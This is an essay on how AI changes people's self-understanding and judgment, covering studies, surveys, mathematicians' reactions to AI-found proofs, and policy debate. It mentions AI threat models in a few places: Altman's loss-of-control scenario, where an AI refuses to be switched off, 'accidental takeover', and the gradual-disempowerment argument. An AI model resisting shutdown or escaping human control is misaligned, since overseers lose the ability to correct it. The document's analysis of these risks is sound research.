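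In the main test, according to Stanford's business school, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships.

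A study with 400 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so a statistically reliable shift can be small. Participants gave their ratings just after reading, so the shift may fade within hours. Santoro and Monin ask whether people will keep finding new ways to set humans apart or will get used to AI and stop feeling the need to.

Freire and colleagues warned that people who treat machines as human may come to regard humans as machines. Kim and McGill tested a similar idea in five studies in *AI induced dehumanization*. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* summarises three of them. People who had seen robots display emotion, for instance by dancing, were more likely to support harsh working conditions, such as housing staff in capsule dormitories or replacing their meals with shakes. In another study, people who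 had encountered an emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating employees.

The remaining study of the three also varied the robot's abilities. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* reports that some participants learned the robot's abilities were roughly human, and others that it had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision. Participants saw people as less human after seeing the dancing robot with ordinary abilities, but the effect reversed when the robot had superhuman vision. Kim and McGill also replicated the basic effect with different materials. According to their *Methodological Details Appendix*, participants came to see people as more like machines, but not more like animals.

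These results may be compatible with Santoro and Monin's, even though the two seem to conflict. Santoro and Monin's readers put more weight on what makes humans special, and they may have been able to emphasize personality and relationships because they didn't believe that machines had any. A robot that seems to have feelings removes that distinction, unless X-ray vision also makes it obviously different from humans. If this is right, a chatbot that comforts people may do more to lower their view of humanity than one that proves theorems. But no experiment has compared the two directly, and both teams measured views of people in general, so a participant could think less of humanity without thinking less of herself.

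*Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects*, an older set of four studies, found that people who tend to see things as human also tend to see other people as less human. This evidence is weaker because it is partly correlational, so a third trait could cause both tendencies.

Who gets the credit can also affect how meaningful a task feels. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to evaluate slogans for a public health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers randomly credited them to an AI system or a human professional. Participants found the task less meaningful when they thought AI had written the slogans, and the label also affected how much effort they were willing to contribute. Since only the label differed, people evidently don't apply Mudd's output standard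 to everything. However, spending a few minutes on someone else's slogans is very different from watching a machine take over one's vocation.

### What people expect to happen to everyone else

Survey questions are more often about the future than about changes people have noticed in themselves. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults whether the growing use of AI would make people better or worse at several things. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 53% expected people to get worse at thinking creatively and 16% expected them to get better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. More respondents also expected people to get worse at making difficult decisions than expected them to get better.

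Elon University's *Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) surveyed about 300 technology experts on a similar question, how AI would change 12 human traits by 2035. They expected mostly harm to nine of the traits, including confidence in one's own abilities, moral judgment, and the sense of identity and purpose. But they were more hopeful than not about decision-making, while the public was pessimistic. The two groups may have had different effects in mind. People with a good AI adviser could make better decisions while becoming worse at deciding alone, and respondents to either survey could have been thinking of either effect. The experts were invited rather than randomly sampled, so their percentages don't represent experts as a whole.

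Neither survey asked respondents how AI had affected their view of themselves. The daily chatbot users Beacock and colleagues interviewed mostly felt more capable, but the same people could, without contradiction, tell a pollster that AI is making other people less intelligent.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians had stronger reasons than most people to reconsider their own abilities. In May, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. A computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed, and September brought a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) complains that whenever he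 was ready to write about AI, another breakthrough forced him to start again. In November, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

Within about a week of the Navier–Stokes news, Terence Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem usually produced new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce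 true statements faster than anyone can absorb them, and that ideas will be lost without people to pass them on. They add that other professions face the same problem, because years of training have developed people's understanding as well as delivering a product.

More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. One who declined was Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

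| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Differences again | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| And again | 6 | 6 | | | |

The last row is always 6, or 3 × 2 × 1, and he found by experiment that fourth powers end in a row of 24s, fifth powers in a row of 120s, and so on. This got him no closer to Fermat, but when a teacher later explained difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

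Gowers objects to the medallists' ranking of understanding above solving. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, he argues, while others, himself included, lean towards seeking understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the first group that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him. If he is right about the range of temperaments, AI threatens the self-image of mathematicians who care most about solving far more than that of the others, because after a machine proves a theorem, a person can still try to understand why it is true but can no longer be the first to prove it.

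### Those who welcome the change

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't digested, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that GPS now does it. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, he thinks we will have learned something about the problems. Nguyen works for a company that builds such machines, but his point about undigested theorems doesn't depend on that.

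András Juhász of Oxford admits that he fears for his job, but he writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, and should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. A professional self-image is easier to give up for someone who never felt included in it. Alice Barbora Tumpach, who describes herself as a female mathematician from a family of immigrants, says in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026) that she has hoped for decades for the cultural change that AI is now forcing.

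M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replied critically to the medallists. He agrees with them about understanding, but says universities have always rewarded people for producing papers, and that it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. He also asks why anyone should assume AI will get better at proving theorems but remain poor at the rest of mathematics.

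That question is hard for anyone who wants to base mathematicians' pride on another ability. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, has the most specific proposal of this kind. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he wants universities to give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which answer "how would you think of that?" Unlike a proof, which starts with definitions and must be correct in every statement, a motivated explanation may begin with a natural idea that fails, and it introduces a definition only once the reader can see the need for one. Sanderson admits that a cynic could call the proposal self-serving, and that no computer will ever certify an explanation the way Lean, a proof-checking language, certifies a proof.

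Sanderson never claims that machines can't write such explanations, and the definition doesn't rule it out. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), Litt judged that, as of September, models still struggled to build theories and identify the right questions, which is a reason to think that some abilities are still distinctively human. Any such list of what machines can't do may soon be out of date, and so may the traits that Santoro and Monin's participants called distinctive, since machines might share them within a year.

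Over about two months, students at the California Institute of Technology changed the aim of a planned AI mathematics event from getting results first to making mathematics clearer. The "Mathathon", which they began planning in August, would have had 100 teams use AI to attack open problems, and Anthropic agreed to give $1 million in computing credits. About 2,000 people applied to take part or to judge, but thousands signed a protest letter drafted by a graduate student. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Tao and a Caltech professor brought the two sides together, and that a student who had signed the letter suggested looking for new proofs of old results instead. One candidate was a proof of more than 250 pages that fills an entire journal issue from 1963. Participants would still use AI under the new format, but Anthropic and the other AI company involved had dropped out by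 the time the students announced it.

### Who signs the proof?

A group of mathematicians, philosophers and historians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorses it. The declaration holds that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans" and should not go to automated systems. It makes people who use AI responsible for the correctness of the result and for its citations. It also lists judgment, along with understanding and clarity, among the things that mathematics produces in the people who do it.

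AI companies have their own ways of assigning authorship. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that the paper on Erdős's problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author. When the blog named the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the whole company deserved the credit. Soon after, Anthropic announced its own disproof, and a reader of Computational Complexity commented that "now we have 'Claude' as an author".

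Bjerre holds that an author is whoever can answer for a work. Claude fails that test, and OpenAI passes only in a limited way, because a company can correct or withdraw a paper but can't explain one at a blackboard. Some mathematicians think instead that whatever produced a valid proof should get the credit, and several gave this as their reason for not signing the Leiden Declaration. Michael Harris, who helped draft the declaration, responds in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. He grants that limiting authorship to humans doesn't follow from the concept of an author, but defends it as a political position. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, thinks it protects the culture of mathematicians more than the values of mathematics.

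Harris argues that mathematicians are deciding what a mathematician is, and that they can still do so while using AI heavily. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* puts the April figure at only 4%, and reports that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new papers in two fields during one week of September. AI had helped with the mathematics in 35% of them, and 56% had no statement on whether AI was used. De Bie then wrote to every author personally, and one replied that AI had found a link they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers.

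### Go, old ciphers and rebuilt games

Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go champion, lost four games out of five to the AI program AlphaGo in 2016. By the time he retired in 2019, he no longer saw the point of being the best player in the world, and he told the news agency Yonhap that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

Other professionals kept playing, and they improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. The quality of human moves changed little for decades and then rose after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that were new to the record, and these novel moves became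 better on average. Some of the novelty may have come from the programs, since a move learned from one would count as new the first time a human played it. Play improved, but measuring only its quality would miss experiences like Lee's.

People who solved historical ciphers for pleasure had fewer left to solve. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Hobbyists at decomp.dev rebuilt the source code of old video games from the finished programs, a job that could take a team of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that AI agents are good at this because software can check the result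 against the original. On 15 October, decomp.dev announced that it was closing. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026) reports that the site blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work.

Go survived AlphaGo because each game is new and players want to beat each other. But a cipher stays solved, and reconstructing the same game a second time is of little use, so a machine that completes all such work takes away the activity as well as the glory. Open problems in mathematics are more like ciphers in this respect. A student can still work on one that a machine has solved, just as the young Gowers spent happy hours on the case of cubes, which Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. But Gowers didn't know about Euler's work, and he might not have bothered if he had.

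Gowers's research group is a better example of people continuing an activity for its own sake. The group hoped to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how humans do it, and language models have now succeeded without the group's insights. Gowers says that one of the main motives for the work has gone, but he still thinks it is valuable to understand how people find proofs. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes the pleasure of exploring the unknown with only one's mind, and suggests that probably no one would stay in mathematics without enjoying the process. That pleasure may be enough reason to do mathematics as a hobby, but a department will probably need another reason to justify its salaries.

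Most mathematicians who have written about the change seem to be coming to see themselves less as people who solve problems and more as people who understand, explain or choose questions. They are not a fair sample, because medallists and professors have already made their names, and people who lose heart and leave rarely write about it. The Leiden Declaration warns that the disruption most affects students and early-career researchers, who had been counting on the old way of earning respect.

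### Doing the work and making the judgment

In all these cases, someone could check the machine's work. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, one Go player wins, a deciphered letter makes sense, and a rebuilt game matches the original. This work is not judgment as defined here, because a rule determines whether an answer is right. Judgment includes deciding which problems are worth solving and whether an explanation is any good. Mathematicians have so far kept these decisions for themselves. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, describes guidance for doctoral students whose central principle is that researchers must keep authority over which questions matter.

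The cases therefore show that people who lose an ability they were proud of can rebuild their self-image around judgment, and that some do so within weeks. Someone who was proud of solving problems, for example, can become proud of choosing which ones to solve. It is much less clear from these cases what people would base their self-image on if machines took over judgment too.

Handing over judgment is also harder to notice. Lee Sedol knew the day he lost, and mathematicians read about Navier–Stokes in the news. A loan officer who accepts the system's recommendation by default suffers no public defeat, so nothing prompts him to ask what he is still good for. He may not even know that he has stopped judging. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, argues that writers and scholars who use AI will insist that their ideas are their own, even though they may be unable to tell. If the same is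 true of decisions, the officer could go on thinking of himself as a good judge of people for years after he stopped judging them, and the change would not show up in a survey of his self-image.

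## Is this a risk of its own, apart from lost jobs and income?

The loan officer who clicks "agree" still has his job and salary, while most public worry about AI and work is about people who lose their jobs. If people lose their judgment only because their work loses its value, then policies against unemployment should address both problems, and the loss of judgment doesn't need a separate name.

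Delegating judgment to AI is a separate risk if it would leave people worse off even when everyone kept a job or received an equal income without one. The distinction matters in practice only if the harm also has a different cause or needs a different remedy. Otherwise, governments could treat both problems at once. The same test works for other dangers from AI if we imagine each danger gone and consider what harm remains.

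### Full pay and nothing to decide

If the bank guaranteed its loan officer's salary for life and he went on accepting every recommendation, the baker would still get a refusal that nobody had weighed. The officer might be losing his skill, and might have started to think of himself as someone who forwards results. People can also lose their jobs and still exercise judgment. A colleague of his has lost her job, and the bank pays her to stay at home. She now chairs a school's governors and decides which pupils to exclude, so she gets more practice at judging than he does.

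Job loss and deference to AI overlap more in their causes than in their harms. Cheap, capable AI is a cause of both. A bank dismisses one officer because a machine costs less, and another officer defers to the machine because clicking to accept its answer is easier than writing out his reasons for disagreeing.

The two risks differ most clearly in their remedies. A guaranteed income would support the dismissed officer without giving anyone practice at judging. A law against dismissing him might even make matters worse if the bank kept him on only to click through the system's recommendations. Having officers record their own view before they see the system's might protect their judgment, but it would not help colleagues who had already lost their jobs.

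Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argues that the harm is distinct in *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* (2023). By "existential" he means a threat to people's way of being human, which could be serious even if it killed no one. He argues that making judgments, such as whom to hire or who should get a loan, is part of being human, and that people will get worse at it the less they do it. He adds that recommendation systems leave less room for chance, and he shares Mudd's worry about student essays. He thinks humanity would survive these changes, but human life would be diminished.

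None of these losses depends on anyone's wages, so Eisikovits describes a separate harm. Its size depends on whether people's judgment fades when they don't use it, as he predicts, and the evidence for that is still thin. Losing chance encounters is a different complaint, since someone could judge well in a life without surprises.

Those who see lost judgment as a side effect of lost work can reply that many adults make their hardest decisions at work. A nurse or a site foreman may make dozens in a shift, and few hobbies require as much judgment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes people losing autonomy as a result of AI displacing human labour. Among experts canvassed by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, some feared that using AI would weaken people's agency and skills, while others feared that mass unemployment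 would take away their identity, structure and purpose.

Lost work could explain much of the harm, but not all of it. The bank's guarantee protects the officer's income but not the economic value of his judgment. He may have stopped judging because the bank no longer needed his judgment, since a bank that did would take care to maintain it. That fits the bank's case, but it doesn't explain why someone asks a chatbot whether to forgive his sister, or why a pensioner asks one how to vote, because nobody ever paid either of them to decide.

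### Obedient machines and many owners

Losing control of AI usually means that systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and nobody can stop them. But people can delegate their judgment even when every system does exactly what its operator wants. The bank gets the quick decisions it wanted, the baker is refused, and the officer still clicks to accept the system's decision. Success in controlling AI might even increase delegation, since it is more reasonable to defer to a system that behaves well.

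The two dangers can still make each other worse. People who cannot judge a system's work are less able to notice when it goes wrong. And a system that everyone obeys would have power without seizing it, a possibility that Sam Altman has described as an accidental takeover.

Concentration of power is harder to separate from this risk. If everyone ran a private model that no company or government could influence, nobody could sway millions of decisions at once, but people who let the model decide for them would still lose practice. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, quote an expert who imagined people handing decisions to tools owned by the same two companies. This would weaken people's critical thinking and increase the owners' influence. Breaking up the companies would address the owners' influence but not people's habit of deferring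 to the tools.

### What institutions need from people

The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment links the loss of work, power and judgment. It holds that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and because these institutions need people's labour, thought and consent. The researchers think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

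Take a government that wants to abolish the old-age pension. It pays its bills with taxes on people's wages, and most people pay without being forced. It needs clerks to stop the payments and police to face the crowd outside the ministry, and some of them have mothers who draw a pension. Any of these people can stall or refuse. Applied to this government, the argument of Kulveit and colleagues runs as follows:

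1. Competition pushes governments and firms towards AI, because those that keep people in charge of every decision are slower and more expensive than their rivals.
2. AI systems come to do most of the work, so wages shrink and the government lives mainly on taxes from AI profits.
3. AI also replaces the clerks and much of the police, so fewer people are in a position to refuse.
4. The government now has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Elections may continue, but it can predict and contain protest.
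5. The loss spreads. Companies that have grown rich on AI use their money to shape laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and so depend less on their citizens. Pensioners fit their argument less well, because most do no paid work, yet governments court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that nobody knows how much influence a vote would have in a country where almost no one works.

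A guaranteed income would not stop this process. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people stay prosperous through share ownership or a basic income while machines make more and more of the decisions. They compare this to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. A basic income could even weaken people's position, because they would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a narrower pathway, in which people who lose their jobs cannot afford to live. A secure income would prevent that.

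### The clerk who no longer refuses

Delegating judgment to AI can weaken people's influence before anyone loses a job. Officials constantly apply rules to cases that the rule-makers did not foresee, and Kulveit and colleagues think this discretion helps keep governments responsive to human needs. A pensions clerk who accepts every AI recommendation keeps his job but gives up his discretion to refuse. Politicians could likewise stay in office while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. They might need still more AI to check the answers.

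Employment figures would not show how much judgment people had handed to AI. Labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, and it could stay there even if workers handed most of their decisions to machines. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, alongside the usual economic statistics.

Kulveit and colleagues' theory is less helpful on self-understanding. They judge institutions by how well they give people what they want, but acknowledge that culture shapes what people want. They note that the modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If people who take advice from machines all day came to want nothing more than good advice, their institutions would fully meet this standard. Kulveit and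 colleagues reply that one can still ask whether a cultural pattern is good for human welfare, but people who disagree about delegation disagree partly about what welfare is.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this account and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. This is a strong assumption, because AI companies need customers, electricity and political permission, and the workers they displace are also customers and voters. If wages collapsed, companies could lose sales and governments could face angry voters long before people were powerless.

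Kulveit and colleagues suggest that rapid growth could hide the shift in power, which partly answers the objection that people would resist it. That objection is strongest if people become poor. Delegating judgment would probably provoke less resistance, because people who hand over a decision usually get something they like in return.

### Where experts rank it

MIT's AI Risk Repository lists "loss of human agency and autonomy" separately from inequality and worsening employment. These are two of the 24 categories into which it sorts most of the 1,725 risks its researchers collected from 74 earlier frameworks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines loss of agency and autonomy as delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control. This may leave people disempowered, less able to shape a fulfilling life, or "cognitively enfeebled".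 Overreliance, which covers misplaced trust and emotional dependence, is also a separate category.

Separate entries don't prove that the risks are separate, because any classification has to draw lines, and the entry for overreliance also mentions weakened autonomy. But the distinction makes sense for a system that never errs, because people could safely trust its answers and still stop making their own decisions.

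Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess the 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. For each risk in their field, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or something comparably bad. Among the experts, 127 reported expertise in loss of agency, compared with 84 in weapons and cyberattacks.

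| Experts' assessment | Loss of agency | Highest figure for any risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | At most 3.44 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with pragmatic countermeasures | 5–10% | 12% |
| Share naming it among their top three concerns | At most 21.6% | 26.8% |

Loss of agency was outside the top five for both severity and concern. The largest reductions the experts expected from new countermeasures were around 10 percentage points, so without them its chance of causing a catastrophe would be higher, but probably no more than about 20%. The five highest severity scores are within 0.05 of each other, so exact positions near the top mean little. Concern was also widely spread. Even weapons and cyberattacks got only about twice the 12.5% share that each risk would have had if all the experts had chosen three risks at random.

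The severity scale is poorly suited to this risk. The experts considered ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. None of these directly measures lost judgment or changed self-understanding, although rights and democratic norms come close. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate each risk by the highest level of harm it reached in any area. This risk could therefore get the lowest rating even if everyone in a country stopped deciding anything, as long as they were safe, well paid and legally free.

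In practice, the experts rated other possible effects of delegation. One gave a 10% chance of severe harm, citing suicides linked to emotional reliance on chatbots and people who lose their sense of purpose when their industry changes. Another counted financial losses above $10,000 as minor harm, and gave a 10% chance of catastrophe because of gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of particular values. An average of such answers combines quite different events. The experts also disagreed about who should act. One held users primarily responsible and wanted them to learn to think critically when they delegate, while another blamed developers, who decide how much autonomy a design leaves people.

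Saeri and colleagues left the welfare of AI systems out of their main charts, partly because none of the ten areas covered harm to AI. They warned readers not to assume from its low ratings that it was unimportant. Similar caution is reasonable for loss of agency. Saeri and colleagues accept that security harms may be easier to picture on their scale than gradual social change. Five years is also a short time for people to lose judgment through lack of practice. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern partly because they expected others to neglect it while action could still prevent the worst.

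Other experts have ranked this risk higher when asked about people's resilience. Contributors to a report by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) worried most about loss of human agency, and saw it affecting both everyday and life-altering choices. Unlike the experts in the Delphi study, they were not comparing it with bioweapons.

### When dependence becomes permanent

Even if most people delegated their judgment to AI, that alone would not make the harm catastrophic. Nearly everyone in a literate society relies on writing to remember things, and such societies have done well. It matters more whether people rely on the same model.

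Suppose a town with 101 voters holds a referendum on building a bypass, and everyone wants the road only if it will reduce traffic. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right and they all decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they all follow an AI model that is right 90% of the time. Each voter is much more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, because the voters now all make the same mistakes. Real voters read the same newspapers and share many prejudices, so their majority would be right less than 98% of the time even without the model. But the example shows that deference can improve every individual's judgment and still make the group's worse. The town also loses the minority who would have kept arguing that the bypass was a mistake.

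The town could still recover by reviewing the traffic two years later and reversing its decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes this kind of dependence from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term future and every realistic way of regaining it. People might remain alive and prosperous throughout. Delegation alone is not enough for permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A prediction of permanent disempowerment needs separate evidence that authority passes to AI, that people's agency erodes as a result, and that they then lose every realistic way of regaining influence.

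By this standard, the bank is only dependent. Its officers may overrule the system, its managers can buy another one, and a regulator can order them to change their procedures. These safeguards could weaken as experienced officers retire. Suppose a country has 10,000 loan officers who learned to judge applications before AI, 250 of them retire each year, and newcomers learn only to operate the system. After 20 years, 5,000 experienced officers remain, and each could train a newcomer. After 40 years there are none, and the country would have to recover the skill from old files or from the machines themselves. Learning from the machines might work, since professional Go players improved by studying AI, but the country would then depend on the machines to regain the skill of judging applications without them.

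Judgment is also harder to recover than other skills, because people need judgment to decide that machines are making too many decisions. If people came to think, as Kant feared, that they needed guidance, they might keep the legal right to take decisions back but never use it.

### Changing course

Institutions have abandoned skills and later revived them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when GPS made it seem unnecessary, and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, so the Navy could turn to it for expertise. Doctors in the Norwegian study did about as well after losing their AI as they had before getting it. Mathematicians organised within weeks in 2026 when they thought AI was damaging their field, although they had not yet handed over the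 judgment they needed to object.

These examples make permanent disempowerment look less likely, but people need time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues call the habits and warnings that societies develop against new dangers "cultural antibodies". People slowly became wiser about mass spam and online radicalisation, for example, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce subtler versions of such problems faster than people can learn to recognise them. An expert in the Delphi study similarly expected overreliance to develop silently and become very hard to reverse once institutions had built it into their work.

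Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem of speed as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the capacity of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them widens. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither quantity has an agreed unit, that a widening gap may still leave a safe margin, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous. Delegated judgment is still a particular concern because C_control depends partly on how well people can judge what the systems do. If delegation weakens that ability, the gap could widen even if the systems stopped improving.

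Going back to human judgment is also much harder for some institutions than for others. The Navy could add a course on navigation without giving up GPS. A bank that returned to weighing each application would answer customers more slowly than its competitors, and its officers would make more mistakes while they relearned the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who resist AI, and it could do the same to those who try to return to human judgment. Any bank might then be free to change course but lose too much business if it did so alone.

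## How did the concern enter policy debate?

A bank that would lose business by handing decisions back to its staff can't solve the problem alone, so someone has to take it to people who can make rules for every bank. Between 2018 and 2026, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, OpenAI head Sam Altman, a Democratic senator, a pope and a Washington think tank all publicly raised some version of the problem. Their worries overlapped a good deal, but their proposals differed. Kissinger wanted a commission, the senator wanted watermarks on AI-generated content, and Altman proposed no rule.

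### A commission of thinkers

When Kissinger first made his argument about reason and human identity, in The Atlantic (2018), he also suggested a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. He contrasted AI with ordinary automation, which achieves goals that people have set, and claimed that AI "establishes its own objectives". If that were true, engineers and regulators would need help, because they mostly know how to achieve goals, rather than which goals to choose. But the claim was too strong for the systems of the time, because even AlphaZero, which found its own way of playing chess, had been given the goal of winning by people.

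By 2021, the White House science office was calling for a "bill of rights" to protect Americans from AI. In The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher accepted the common worries about privacy and biased decisions on hiring and loans, but also raised questions that such a bill would not settle. They asked whether a family should visit a nursing-home resident less if an AI keeps her company and reminds her to take her pills, and whether a commander in the fog of war should follow an AI's recommendation if doing so could lead to deaths.

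They proposed two efforts. The first would examine what AI does to human perception, thought and relationships, as well as its legal and practical effects. The second would bring in people besides developers and regulators, including doctors, farming experts, psychologists and historians. In the United States, a government-run commission of thinkers from many fields would look for a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it.

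They gave this commission no powers or deadline and named no decision that it should reserve for people. Schmidt had just finished chairing a more practical commission on AI and national security. Congress wrote a number of that commission's recommendations into defence law, but those concerned things a legislature can fund or order, such as research and training. It is harder to say what Congress would do with a finding about the role of human reason.

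Some on the left distrusted the people raising the concern. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* covered an appearance by Kissinger and Schmidt at the Council on Foreign Relations under the heading "Our Ruling Class". This is a fair worry about their remedy, since a commission of eminent thinkers might well consist of people much like them, but it doesn't answer their argument.

### Altman's third danger

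On 22 July 2025, Altman spoke to bankers and regulators at a conference on capital rules for large banks. When an audience member asked what kept him up at night and how to prevent it, he described three categories of danger (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025).

The first risk is misuse: an enemy of the United States might get superintelligence before anyone else has a system strong enough to defend against it, and use it to design a bioweapon, bring down the power grid or rob the financial system. The second is loss of control, in which an AI refuses to let people switch it off. Altman worried less about this than about misuse, but thought it would be very grave if it happened.

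He found the third category harder to imagine but "quite scary". In it, "the models kind of accidentally take over the world", with no attack or machine rebellion. AI systems become so much a part of society, and so much smarter than people, that everyone has to rely on them without understanding what they do. Society could then drift in a strange direction even though no one intended harm.

Altman illustrated the idea with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person choosing among a program's suggested moves could still beat the program playing alone. Altman thought this period lasted two or three months, but it lasted much longer. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs. Altman was right that the programs later became so strong that the person only made things worse. He also pointed out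 that chess is more popular than ever, because people like watching other people play.

He gave one current and one future example of the third danger. Some young people, he said, tell ChatGPT everything about their lives and friends and then do "whatever it says". He called this very common and said OpenAI was trying to work out what to do about it. He thought there would be something bad and dangerous about people collectively living as an AI told them to, even if ChatGPT gave much better advice than any human therapist.

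In Altman's example of the future, a president of the United States can't do better than follow the recommendations of a system called ChatGPT-7, but can't really understand them. Altman also imagined handing OpenAI over to the same system. Each decision might be right on its own, but together they would move a large part of society's decision-making to a system that keeps changing in ways people don't fully understand.

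Thomas Smith similarly argues that doctors can be right to defer to AI in each case and still produce a bad result overall. But he fears that doctors will lose a skill, whereas Altman's president never had the ability to match the machine. Keeping officials in practice would therefore do little to help her. She would need a system that provided explanations for its advice, or a rule that left some decisions to her even when the machine would decide better.

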